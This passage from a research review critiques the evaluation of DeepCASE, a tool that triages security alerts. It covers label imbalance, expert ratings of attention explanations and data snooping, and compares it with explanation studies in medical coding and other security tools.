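Teuwen and colleagues trained DeepCASE on 20% of each version and tested it on the remaining 80%, after setting aside the first 1% to choose the settings. They ran each version five times, and the table gives the average results on the test data. The first and last columns are calculated from their published counts. The last column adds the rejected alerts to those labelled "Incident", which together are the alerts an analyst would still have to read.

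| Version | Harmless alerts per incident alert | Incident alerts rejected | Incident alerts labelled "Incident" | Harmless alerts rejected | Alerts left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 31,500 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 104,900 |
| Lightly filtered | 5,500 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 193,500 |
| Moderately filtered | 350 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 11.0% | 24,500 |
| Heavily filtered | 130 | 28.3% | 71.7% | 14.9% | 12,300 |

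On the unfiltered data, DeepCASE labelled only about five incident alerts per run, three of them wrongly, and rejected the other 610. A rejected alert still reaches an analyst, so rejecting attack alerts is much better than labelling them harmless. In their main measure, the relaxed F1-score, Teuwen and colleagues count a rejected incident alert as a success and a rejected harmless alert as a false alarm. But only about one in 170 of the alerts left for analysts to read would have belonged to an attack, compared with one in 20 on the heavily filtered data.

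DeepCASE performed worse with light filtering. It rejected more harmless alerts than before and wrongly labelled about 21,600 others as incidents, although that number varied a lot between runs. Only the moderate filter produced the improvement.

These results differ greatly from the original evaluation, in which DeepCASE recognised nearly all the attacks it labelled. Part of the reason may be that roughly one in every 230 alerts in the Lastline data was an attack, a rate between those of the moderately and heavily filtered versions here. Teuwen and colleagues suspect that Lastline also counted failed attacks, whereas their SOC counts only successful ones. They cite a study of another SOC where attacks were even rarer than in their unfiltered data, with 227 among 115 million alerts, or about one in 500,000.

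### How close the attention came to the ratings

The first expert, from the cooperating SOC, rated hundreds of contexts of incident alerts. Teuwen and colleagues pooled the cosine similarities from the five runs of each version into one curve.

They report that about 25% of DeepCASE's vectors were identical to the expert's and about 50% scored 0.75 or higher. On the unfiltered data, about 30% scored 0.25 or lower, and they consider those explanations incorrect.

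Most of the vectors that look identical probably come from contexts with a single type of alert, which always score 1, or from contexts where the attention is so concentrated that a score such as 0.9998 looks like 1 on a plot. With two or more types of alert, a perfect match is practically impossible, because the expert's totals would need exactly the same proportions as the network's.

In the second case, DeepCASE picked the same alert as the expert from several candidates, but in the first it had no choice to make. If the whole quarter belonged to the first case and the other percentages also held on the unfiltered data, only a third of the remaining explanations would have scored 0.75 or more, and 40% would have scored 0.25 or less.

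Teuwen and colleagues report no score for equal weights or for shuffled ratings, which would have distinguished these cases. Without such a baseline, a score of 0.75 is hard to interpret, because random ratings can reach it in contexts with few types of alert. Attack contexts may well have few types, because malware that keeps contacting its server will keep triggering the same rule.

Scores of 0.25 or less are more informative because chance rarely produces them unless both vectors are concentrated on a few types. They usually mean that most of the attention went to alerts the expert considered irrelevant.

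If the expert gave every alert in a context a 0, the similarity is undefined, and the software may have recorded it as 0. Teuwen and colleagues don't say how they treated these contexts, but they do report that the experts struggled most with contexts that had no relevant alerts, because it was unclear what attention should mean there. Some of the 30% may therefore be cases with no right answer.

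### Two experts compared

A second expert from the same SOC independently rated a random 11% of the contexts. A researcher also did the rating task, but Teuwen and colleagues published figures only for the two experts.

| Level of agreement | DeepCASE and first expert | First and second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | about 25% | about 40% |
| High | about 50% at 0.75 or more | more than 60% above 0.8 |
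| Low | about 30% at 0.25 or less (unfiltered) | about 20% below 0.4 |

Teuwen and colleagues write that they "cannot draw strong conclusions" about whether the explanations are correct, because the experts agreed with each other about as much as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert. Earlier in the paper, they had interpreted the same figures as high agreement and used them to justify treating the first expert's ratings as the standard.

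The published figures suggest that the experts were somewhat closer to each other than DeepCASE was to the first expert, at least on the unfiltered data. More than 60% of the comparisons between experts scored above 0.8, and about 20% scored below 0.4. When DeepCASE was compared with the first expert, only about half of the comparisons passed even the lower threshold of 0.75, and about 30% scored 0.25 or lower.

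The gap could still be noise. If the second expert rated 11% of 616 contexts, that is about 68. With 68 independent contexts, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the real margin is probably wider because contexts from the same attack are far from independent. Teuwen and colleagues therefore seem right to be cautious, even if "about as much" is generous to DeepCASE.

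Two experts from the same SOC scored below 0.4 when compared with each other on a fifth of the contexts, so an expert's ratings are an unreliable standard for DeepCASE there. Where DeepCASE scored low, the second expert may sometimes have agreed with it rather than with the first. Scoring DeepCASE against both experts on the shared contexts would show how often this happened, but Teuwen and colleagues report only the comparison with the first.

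The experts' disagreement is less surprising given how analysts work. Kersten and colleagues worked with three senior specialists to develop a 13-step process for investigating alerts. One step is to look at the surrounding alerts, and others involve the content of the traffic, the type of machine and signs that the attack succeeded. The experts who rated DeepCASE's contexts had only the alert messages to work from.

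Kersten and colleagues also found that junior analysts judged alerts from attacks more accurately when they followed a structured process. Five analysts who followed it were correct in 39 of 44 cases, compared with 29 of 44 for five who did not. The groups were small, and the analysts were deciding whether to escalate an alert, not rating relevance. Even so, clearer instructions might also bring two experts' relevance ratings closer together, particularly for contexts in which nothing seems relevant.

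### Explaining an alert that DeepCASE rejected

The expert's ratings were meant to check DeepCASE's explanations of incident alerts, but on the unfiltered data DeepCASE rejected 99.2% of those alerts. A rejected alert has no risk label, so its attention totals have no label to explain.

What the totals describe depends on why DeepCASE rejected the alert. If the nearest cluster was too far away, the totals are at least what DeepCASE used to search for a match, and an analyst could read them as a description of the context that matched nothing. If the confidence was too low, DeepCASE would have discarded the attention vector as unreliable, so scoring it against an expert tests something the software would not use. If the type of alert was absent from the training data, the network never learned to predict it, so there is little reason to expect its attention to be relevant.

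The published code of DeepCASE returns a different number for each reason it rejects an alert, but Teuwen and colleagues report a single total for all rejections. They don't split the explanation scores by outcome, and nothing in their method suggests that they left rejected alerts out of those scores. If they did, the curve for the unfiltered data would be based on about five alerts per run, or 25 in all, which is far too few to support percentages.

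Attention could still be useful for a rejected alert, because the analyst has to investigate it by hand and a good pointer to the relevant earlier alerts would save time. The expert's ratings measure that usefulness. But an analyst should treat the display only as a suggestion about where to start, because DeepCASE did not classify the alert.

This also complicates the comparison between versions. DeepCASE labelled 71.7% of the incident alerts in the heavily filtered data, so most of the explanations there came with a label. Agreement rose from the unfiltered to the heavily filtered version, but this largely compares attention on rejected alerts with attention on labelled ones. The existing scores should be enough to test whether experts agree more with DeepCASE's explanations when it labels an alert. If they do, an analyst could trust the display more in those cases.

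### Whether lower imbalance improved the explanations

Teuwen and colleagues report that the vectors from the filtered versions were usually closer to the expert's ratings than those from the unfiltered version, and that the heavily filtered version also appeared to do better than the lightly filtered one. They base this on the plotted curves, without an average score or a significance test. They conclude that tuning the rules helps DeepCASE give correct explanations. In the abstract, they go further and attribute the effect to label imbalance.

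The researchers have good evidence that imbalance affects the classification results. Filtering changes several things at once, including the dataset's size, the number of alert types and the variety of contexts. So they built 12 control datasets that changed some of these characteristics but not others, and ran DeepCASE five times on each.

In the most informative control, they kept every incident alert and deleted harmless sequences at random until the dataset was as small as a filtered one. This reduced the imbalance without targeting noisy rules. When the dataset matched the size of the heavily filtered version, DeepCASE labelled 72.8% of the incident alerts correctly, compared with 71.7% after real filtering. When it matched the moderately filtered version, DeepCASE labelled 49.2% correctly, compared with 54.3%. So DeepCASE recognised attacks about as well after random deletion as it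 did after noisy rules were removed.

A regression over all 80 runs is consistent with this. When label imbalance rose by one standard deviation, the relaxed F1-score fell by 1.03 standard deviations. The next largest effect, from the variety of contexts, was 0.04. Teuwen and colleagues left out the imbalance between types of alert because it was too closely correlated with the other characteristics, and they accept that it may account for part of the effect.

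The explanations have no such controls, because no expert rated contexts from the control datasets. Teuwen and colleagues reply that the contexts could contain different alerts in every run, so each run would have needed new ratings. That is a reasonable defence for a small project, since with 12 datasets, five runs and up to 616 contexts each, the expert could have had to rate about 37,000 contexts.

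It is less convincing for the random-deletion control, where they removed whole sequences, each consisting of an alert and its context. If the remaining sequences kept their original contexts, the expert's ratings for the unfiltered data would still apply wherever the context settings were the same. They could then have retrained DeepCASE on the smaller dataset and scored it against those ratings.

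Without this control, the scores could have risen for reasons other than better attention. Filtering can change which alerts fill the context. Teuwen and colleagues note that very frequent alerts can push relevant ones out of it, and they expect two similar tools, NoDoze and AlertPro, to have comparable problems.

Suppose a machine triggers an alert for a packed executable and one for a self-signed certificate, then 15 alerts about a gaming client, and finally a beaconing alert. With a context of 15, DeepCASE's input for the beaconing alert includes only the gaming alerts. The expert rates them all 0, and the software records a similarity of 0. If the SOC switches off the gaming rule, the context contains the executable and certificate alerts instead, and the expert rates both 1. An explanation with equal weight on every real alert would then score 1, the best possible value instead of the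 worst, although the weighting method is just as crude as before.

This would benefit the analyst, who would see better evidence on the screen, but the network would not be choosing any better among the alerts it receives. An attacker could also exploit the same weakness by deliberately triggering harmless alerts, and Ndichu and colleagues list a theoretical vulnerability to injected events among DeepCASE's limitations.

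It is unclear how often filtering changed the rated contexts. If the attacked machines had previously unused addresses, as in the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, they may have had few unrelated alerts even before filtering. The filters would then have changed little in those contexts, and something else would have to explain the higher scores.

One candidate is the settings, which Teuwen and colleagues chose separately for each version:

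| Setting | Unfiltered | Lightly filtered | Moderately filtered | Heavily filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum alerts in context | 15 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Maximum age of alerts | 1 day | 1 month | 1 day | 1 week |
| Label smoothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Size of the network's summary | 64 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

The first two settings determined what the expert had to rate, and the last two affected how the network learned its attention. A difference between two versions could come from any of these settings. Using separate settings for each version is fair for comparing classification but makes the explanations harder to compare.

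They also ran all four versions with the settings of van Ede and colleagues, which limit the context to ten alerts from the past day. The longer or older contexts in the table contain every such context, so their ratings would cover it too. Scoring these runs would have taken almost no extra work and ruled out the settings as an explanation.

Teuwen and colleagues intended their search for settings to favour recognising attacks, but it is also unclear how it could have done so. They ran the search on the first 1% of the data, and their published counts place practically all 616 incident alerts in the later test portion.

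### Incident alerts copied into the training data

All the attacks fell in the test portion, so DeepCASE would have had no incident alerts to train on. Teuwen and colleagues therefore copied randomly chosen incident sequences from the test data into the training data until incidents made up a similar percentage of both. This took about 154 copies, because the training portion is a quarter of the size of the test portion. So DeepCASE was trained on roughly a quarter of the incident alerts in the test, along with their contexts.

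They acknowledge that this is a form of data snooping, the use of test data in training, and that it may inflate DeepCASE's performance on incidents. They argue that they wanted to compare levels of imbalance, not to predict how DeepCASE would do in a real SOC, and that the copying affected all versions equally. They add that DeepCASE still did distinctly worse on incidents than on harmless alerts.

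The number of copies was about the same in every version, but they probably had more influence in the filtered ones. The 154 copies were spread among nearly five million training sequences in the unfiltered version, but fewer than 20,000 in the heavily filtered one. A network is much more likely to memorise a sequence that appears once in every 130 examples than one that appears once in every 31,500. Some of the improvement with filtering, in both labels and explanations, could therefore come from DeepCASE recognising contexts from its training data. Scoring the copied and uncopied alerts separately would show how much.

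If anything, the copying makes the results on the unfiltered data look worse. DeepCASE labelled only about five incident alerts per run on that data, so it must have rejected nearly all of the 154 it had already seen. The minimum cluster size may have contributed, because a cluster in that version needed at least 50 similar sequences, and 154 copies of alerts from ten different attacks would rarely provide that many. But the lightly filtered version needed only five, and DeepCASE still rejected 98.4%.

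## Expert and user studies in medicine, text and other security tools

The expert ratings of DeepCASE come from a single SOC and ten attacks. The closest comparison is in medicine, where researchers have been checking similar explanations with physicians and professional coders since 2018. The results depend heavily on what people were asked to do. One physician accepted nearly half of the passages with the most attention, but when medical professionals marked the evidence themselves, attention matched their markings poorly. In security, researchers have mostly published explanations without testing them on analysts.

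### A physician judges passages for diagnosis codes

Hospitals describe each patient's stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), partly for billing. Coders choose the codes by reading documents such as the discharge summary, which is often about 1,500 words long. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built CAML, a network that predicts the codes from the summary. It computes a separate set of attention weights for each code, so it can highlight different passages for two codes given to the same patient.

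A physician reviewed 100 randomly drawn predicted codes, with four passages for each, without being told which methods had selected the passages. Each passage consisted of the four consecutive words a method ranked highest, plus five words on either side. The physician selected every passage that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

| Source of the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
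|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The first column appears to include the highly informative passages. If so, the physician rejected more than half of the passages with the most attention, and the paper's claim that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment" is too strong.

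The method in the second row searches the summary for the four words most similar to the code's official description. It doesn't use a classifier, so its passages can't explain why CAML predicted a code, yet the physician approved of them about as often as of CAML's own. Mullenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the search had an unfair advantage, because they left out cases where it found no similar words, which happens for about 12% of all codes in the test data.

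In one example, the code was for systolic heart failure, and the passage to which CAML gave the most attention described a leaking heart valve. The physician did not select that passage, but rated one chosen by logistic regression, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative. As with the DeepCASE ratings, the physician's judgment can't show whether CAML relied on the passage about the valve.

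With 100 codes, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap between attention and logistic regression could be due to chance. The ranking also changed when Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) reused the physician's ratings in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. They had to retrain or rebuild the methods and match the passages to them as well as they could, because the records no longer showed which method had selected which passage. In this reconstruction, attention rose from 46 to 54 and overtook the search by description, while the convolutional network rose from 36 to 46 and overtook logistic regression.

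As an alternative to attention, Wood-Doughty and colleagues also trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to imitate a variant of CAML, and highlighted the words with the largest coefficients. They had no physician to judge the new passages, so they trained a classifier on the old ratings to predict the physician's verdict. The classifier predicted approval for 65 of 99 passages from the linear models and 48 from the CAML variant's attention.

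This is weak evidence about physicians. On cases it had not seen, the classifier predicted the physician's verdict correctly 60.6% of the time. By their count, the physician had approved about 42% of the original passages, so always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time. Their evidence for faithfulness is also indirect, because they measured how closely the linear models reproduced the network's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial networks show that similar predictions can have very different explanations.

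### Professionals mark the evidence themselves

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, had medical professionals mark the text that supports each code in 150 discharge summaries. They compared these markings with the attention of three networks, CAML, LAAT (recurrent) and PLM-ICD (a transformer). They also tested a method that links medical terms in the text to codes, and several language models, of which Gemini 2-Flash did best. The table shows token F1, first counting only matches at the same position in the text and then counting matches anywhere.

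| Source of the highlights | Same position | Any position |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| LAAT's attention | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| PLM-ICD's attention | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Linked medical terms | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 30.1% | 37.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the networks' explanations do not align with human ones. This is broadly right, but the table exaggerates the problem. The professionals marked about 13 tokens per code on average, while the attention methods had to select 200. If the software selected 200 tokens for each code and included all 13, F1 would still be only

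$$\frac{2 \times 13}{200 + 13} = 0.12$$

So PLM-ICD's 8.8% is closer to the best possible score than it looks. Selecting 50 tokens would raise the best possible score to about 41%. In a separate test with 50 tokens and the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD scored about 12%, a large gap that the number of selected tokens can't explain.

Gemini's task was also easier because Li and colleagues gave it the code and asked it to find supporting text. Its highlights therefore explain why the code might be right, not why a network predicted it. If a hospital showed Gemini's passages beside PLM-ICD's codes, coders would probably find the passages more convincing than attention, but they would learn nothing from them about PLM-ICD's mistakes.

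Li and colleagues also tested whether the words with the most attention were useful to the networks. When PLM-ICD received only the 200 tokens with the most attention, between 11% and 16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% with the 50 most common codes and by 25% with the full set. These tokens were therefore useful to the network, although they overlapped little with what the professionals marked. Vashishth and colleagues found the reverse with film reviews.

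In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that model highlights overlap highly with the evidence marked by professional coders. They used records from 302 hospital stays in which coders had marked the evidence, and tested transformers using attention multiplied by a gradient score to produce the highlights. In about 80% of 586 test cases, the highlights from their best model contained at least one token that the coders had marked. This model had also been trained on marked evidence.

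Requiring only one shared token is a lenient criterion, particularly since the models tended to highlight more text than the coders had marked. Exact matches were much less common. Beckh and colleagues defend the criterion on the grounds that a coder often only needs to find the right part of a long document.

They also found that a mismatch can be misleading. In about half of the cases where the highlighted text and the text marked by the coder shared no token, the two had the same meaning, for example because the diagnosis appeared twice and the coder had marked the other mention. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged this from the words alone.

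Other highlights were harder to classify. For shingles, a model highlighted "acyclovir", a drug used to treat it. A coder may reject a treatment as evidence for a diagnosis, but a network could easily have learned to use it. Removing the highlight would make the explanation more acceptable to the coder but might make it less faithful to the model.

The choice of cases is a problem here, as it is in the ratings of DeepCASE. The best model failed to predict the code in 212 of the 586 cases, so the highlights there explain a code it did not assign, much like attention totals for an alert that DeepCASE rejected. The cases also leave out codes that the model assigned wrongly, because coders had marked no evidence for them, even though a coder would most need a reliable explanation for those codes.

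The human markings also varied with the team that made them. One team of coders had marked enough evidence to justify each code, and another had marked all the evidence. In the notes that both teams read, they agreed on 331 codes, but the first team's evidence was a strict subset of the second's for only 55 of them. Identical selections may not have counted as strict subsets, and the teams followed different coding rules, so the real disagreement was probably smaller. Even so, a model that matched one team closely could look much worse against the other.

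### Changing the weights on clinical notes

None of these comparisons tested whether a model could make the same prediction with different highlights. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) tested this on records from intensive care and from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. The models predicted outcomes such as readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

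Attention agreed only modestly with gradients, as in the earlier experiments by Jain and Wallace on hospital notes. The mean correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for a BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Shuffling the attention weights, or replacing them with very different ones found by a search, barely changed the prediction in most cases. For one patient, the search moved attention to other words while the output went from 0.694 to 0.699.

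They also tried attention weights with a clear meaning, taken from a logistic regression model trained on the same notes. They passed the size of each word's coefficient through a softmax to get the weights. They then either put these weights into a network that had learned its own attention, or trained a network with them from the start. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

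| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Regression weights after training | Regression weights from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

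Attention clearly helps with these long notes, so the objection that the task doesn't need it is weaker here than for sorting news articles. But the network doesn't need the particular weights it learned. The regression weights often differed considerably from the learned ones and worked nearly as well, except when Jain and colleagues swapped them into the trained network for the 25 conditions.

The regression weights favour words associated with the outcome, so this result does not mean that any weights would work. The comparison also lacks a version with equal weights, so it does not rule out that some of the benefit of attention comes from giving the output layer direct access to every part of a note of nearly 4,000 tokens.

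No physician rated the weights in this study. A physician who approved of the learned weights would have approved one of several displays that fit the same prediction.

### Whether heat maps help people predict a model

A display could be useful even if experts disagree with parts of it, as long as it helps people recognise when the model is likely to be wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022) tested this in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool. None had a background in computer vision, deep learning or language processing.

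The participants saw photographs of birds and the species that an image classifier had predicted. One group received no explanations. Five groups also saw heat maps of the image regions that mattered for the prediction, with a different method for each group, including Grad-CAM and LIME. The last three groups instead saw explanations of which concepts mattered, which features had to be present or absent, or what change to the image would have led to another answer.

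After this introduction, participants predicted whether the classifier would get further images right. Akula and Zhu scored these predictions separately for the images it classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly. Suppose the classifier gets 60 images right and 40 wrong, and a participant expects success on 45 of the 60 and failure on 10 of the 40. The participant's justified positive trust is 75%, and the justified negative trust is 25%. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. Someone who trusts every classification would score 100% for positive trust and 0% for negative trust, so blind trust does not count as a good result.

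The groups with heat maps did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any of these measures. The groups that saw concepts or changes to the image did significantly better than those with heat maps. They also rated their explanations more useful, at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heat maps.

In another test, participants rated the reliability of three classifiers of different quality after seeing only images that all three had classified correctly. A good explanation should help people identify the better classifier even when the answers are the same. Heat maps again helped no more than giving no explanation.

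The title claims more than the experiment can support. Akula and Zhu call the heat maps attention, but the methods calculate them from gradients, internal features or the effect of hiding parts of the image, and none displays softmax attention weights. With about 20 people per group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the heat maps might have helped a little without the study detecting it. An extra experiment on how reliance changes over several sessions had only eight participants for nine conditions, which is too few to conclude anything.

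The results are still relevant to DeepCASE because its display also shows where the weight is, but not what about those alerts mattered or what change would have led to another label. An analyst may learn more from this display than a student learns from a highlighted wing, since each alert has a name and a known meaning. Nobody has run the equivalent test with analysts and DeepCASE.

### Explanations in other security tools

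*DeepEAD* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) builds on the ideas of DeepCASE to look for suspicious logins in system logs. For each event, it reads up to ten events before and ten after, and gives a separate attention weight to each of four attributes, such as the type of login and whether it succeeded. An analyst could therefore see that a failed login mattered because it failed.

Wang and colleagues tested detection on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had staged attacks. On one day with 9 million normal events and 261 attack events, DeepEAD reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.971, compared with 0.920 for DeepCASE. Their tables also mark DeepEAD as explainable because its design applies attention directly to the attributes, not because of a test result.

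Wang and colleagues offer average weights and two heat maps as evidence for the explanations. On average, the events closest in time received the most attention, which they consider consistent with their assumption that nearby events are more relevant. In the one attack they show, the highest weights were on events several places away, which they suggest may be due to a repeated pattern of logins. Both explanations sound reasonable, but they came up with them after looking at the weights and did not check them by deleting the highlighted events or asking an expert.

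Without labelled attacks, DeepEAD flags an event when it is not among those the network predicted as most likely. The attention weights then belong to a prediction that something else would happen. When labels are available, Wang and colleagues keep the attention part of the network fixed and train new layers to recognise attacks. In both cases, as in DeepCASE, the displayed weights come from predicting events, although the analyst sees them as reasons for an alarm.

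A 2026 project compared attention with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP for any type of model, on the same alarms. The researchers trained an Anomaly Transformer, a neural network that looks for unusual points in a series, on network traffic described by 114 features. They found minimal overlap between the features that attention highlighted and those that KernelSHAP ranked as important. They recommend showing both attention, to indicate when the anomaly happened, and KernelSHAP, to indicate which features raised the score.

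The two methods may well answer different questions, but minimal overlap could also mean that at least one of them is wrong. The researchers propose treating agreement between the methods as a sign of confidence, which will be of little use if the methods rarely agree. They leave faithfulness scores, and tests of whether the explanations make decisions faster and more accurate, to future work, so neither experts nor deletion tests have shown which features to trust.

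In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) present EXP-SEC, a system that isolates the network packets that probably caused an alert, estimates the importance of overlapping groups of features, and translates the result into terms that analysts use. It beat an earlier system, xNIDS, on measures that account for these groups and did about as well on conventional ones. Kumar and Thing also demonstrate the explanation format on one detection system, but their summary of the evaluation includes no analyst ratings. The translation step needs a separate check because it can make an explanation easier to understand but less faithful to what the detector used.

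*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) also relies on computed scores. It applies LIME, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients to a recurrent network that identifies important alerts, and scores the explanations for faithfulness, complexity, reliability and robustness. These scores can rank explanation methods, but they don't show whether an analyst would look in the right place.

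A rare exception is *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), which used seven methods, none based on attention, to explain a recurrent network's output for ten log events. An expert with over ten years of experience reviewed the results. About half of the methods ranked a routine message about receiving data as very important, but the expert thought it should not have been chosen and would have picked a message about a process ending. The expert also needed help to read the colours and wanted to know each method's level of confidence.

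For a detector of malicious PDF files, a different expert wanted to discard every method that did not rank certain image features at the top. Choosing methods this way would favour those that confirm what the expert already believes. But the same expert also became interested in an author-field feature that SHAP had highlighted and that the expert had never considered a sign of malware. The feature could be a real sign of malware or reflect a flaw in the training data. These are anecdotes, since each application had only one expert, but they show why an explanation is sometimes useful because it differs from what an expert expects.

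### What analysts ask for

User studies are often missing across the field. Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, reviewed explanations for uses ranging from malware detection to alert management, including an attention-based display for phishing websites that highlights characters in the address, text and images. Teuwen and colleagues cite this review's 14% figure for user studies.

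In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) collected 248 survey responses from analysts and interviewed 24 people (nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3). The interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence behind an alert and the next step to take. Few mentioned using detailed feature scores during triage. Several wanted information about their own organisation, such as how important a machine is or whether a similar alert had turned out to be an attack.

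They also complained that tools explain alerts one at a time. One analyst described having to work out whether several serious alerts belonged to the same incident. These complaints support DeepCASE's basic idea of displaying earlier alerts instead of abstract features. But the analyst must still work out how the alerts are connected, and the attention totals do not preserve the order of the alerts.

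Rastogi and colleagues report that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, so approval can be a misleading measure of explanations. One analyst reasoned that extra information would still save time in the 60% of cases where it was right. This may be true if the analyst can tell which 40% to ignore, but a convincing explanation of a wrong label makes that harder.

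The detailed findings come mostly from the interviews. Rastogi and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, so the sample may not represent analysts in general. They also propose a curve in which trust rises and then falls as the amount of explanation increases. They drew it by converting interview statements into trust scores, so it summarises what analysts said about trust, not how they behaved.

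Rastogi and colleagues report one performance result, from a simulated security operations center (SOC) in which analysts triaged ten alerts. With explanations adapted to the analyst's role, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. They do not report the number of analysts or whether the analysts judged the alerts correctly. Faster triage is an improvement only if analysts don't miss more attacks. Trust that matches the model's confidence may also be misplaced, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

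### Why the study designs disagree

The results for CAML conflict most clearly. A physician found its most attended passage informative for 46 of 100 codes, but its attention had an F1-score of 6.5% in the comparison with professionals' markings. The datasets, the versions of the coding system and the amount of highlighted text all differ, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Much of the gap would probably remain even with the same data, because a rater can accept a passage that they wouldn't have chosen independently.

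An expert who judges a highlight only has to decide whether it makes sense. If an attack involved five earlier alerts and the display highlights one of them, the expert might well approve. If the expert instead rated all the alerts without seeing the display, comparing those ratings with the highlights would show that four were missing. Judging highlights therefore suits a tool that only has to give the analyst a starting point, but it is a poor way to find omissions.

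Independent ratings have the opposite weakness: they can penalise good alternatives. Beckh and colleagues saw this when a model highlighted another mention of the right diagnosis. The same could happen when two alerts always occur together and an expert marks only one, even though the expert might have accepted the other if the display had suggested it. The experts who rated DeepCASE's contexts had a harder task than the physician, so their results are not directly comparable with the physician's approval rate.

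Measuring people's performance avoids asking them what they think of the explanation, but the result depends on the task. Akula and Zhu measured whether people could predict a classifier's mistakes. A SOC would care more about whether analysts find the attack, and an explanation could help with one task and not the other. For example, passages selected by a separate language model might help an analyst quickly find the infected machine, but not predict when the classifier will fail.

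People's ratings may also not show a difference that a performance test detects. In the bird experiment, the eight groups with explanations did not differ significantly in how understandable and accurate they rated the explanations. Yet the groups that saw concepts or changes to the image were significantly better at predicting when the classifier would be right.
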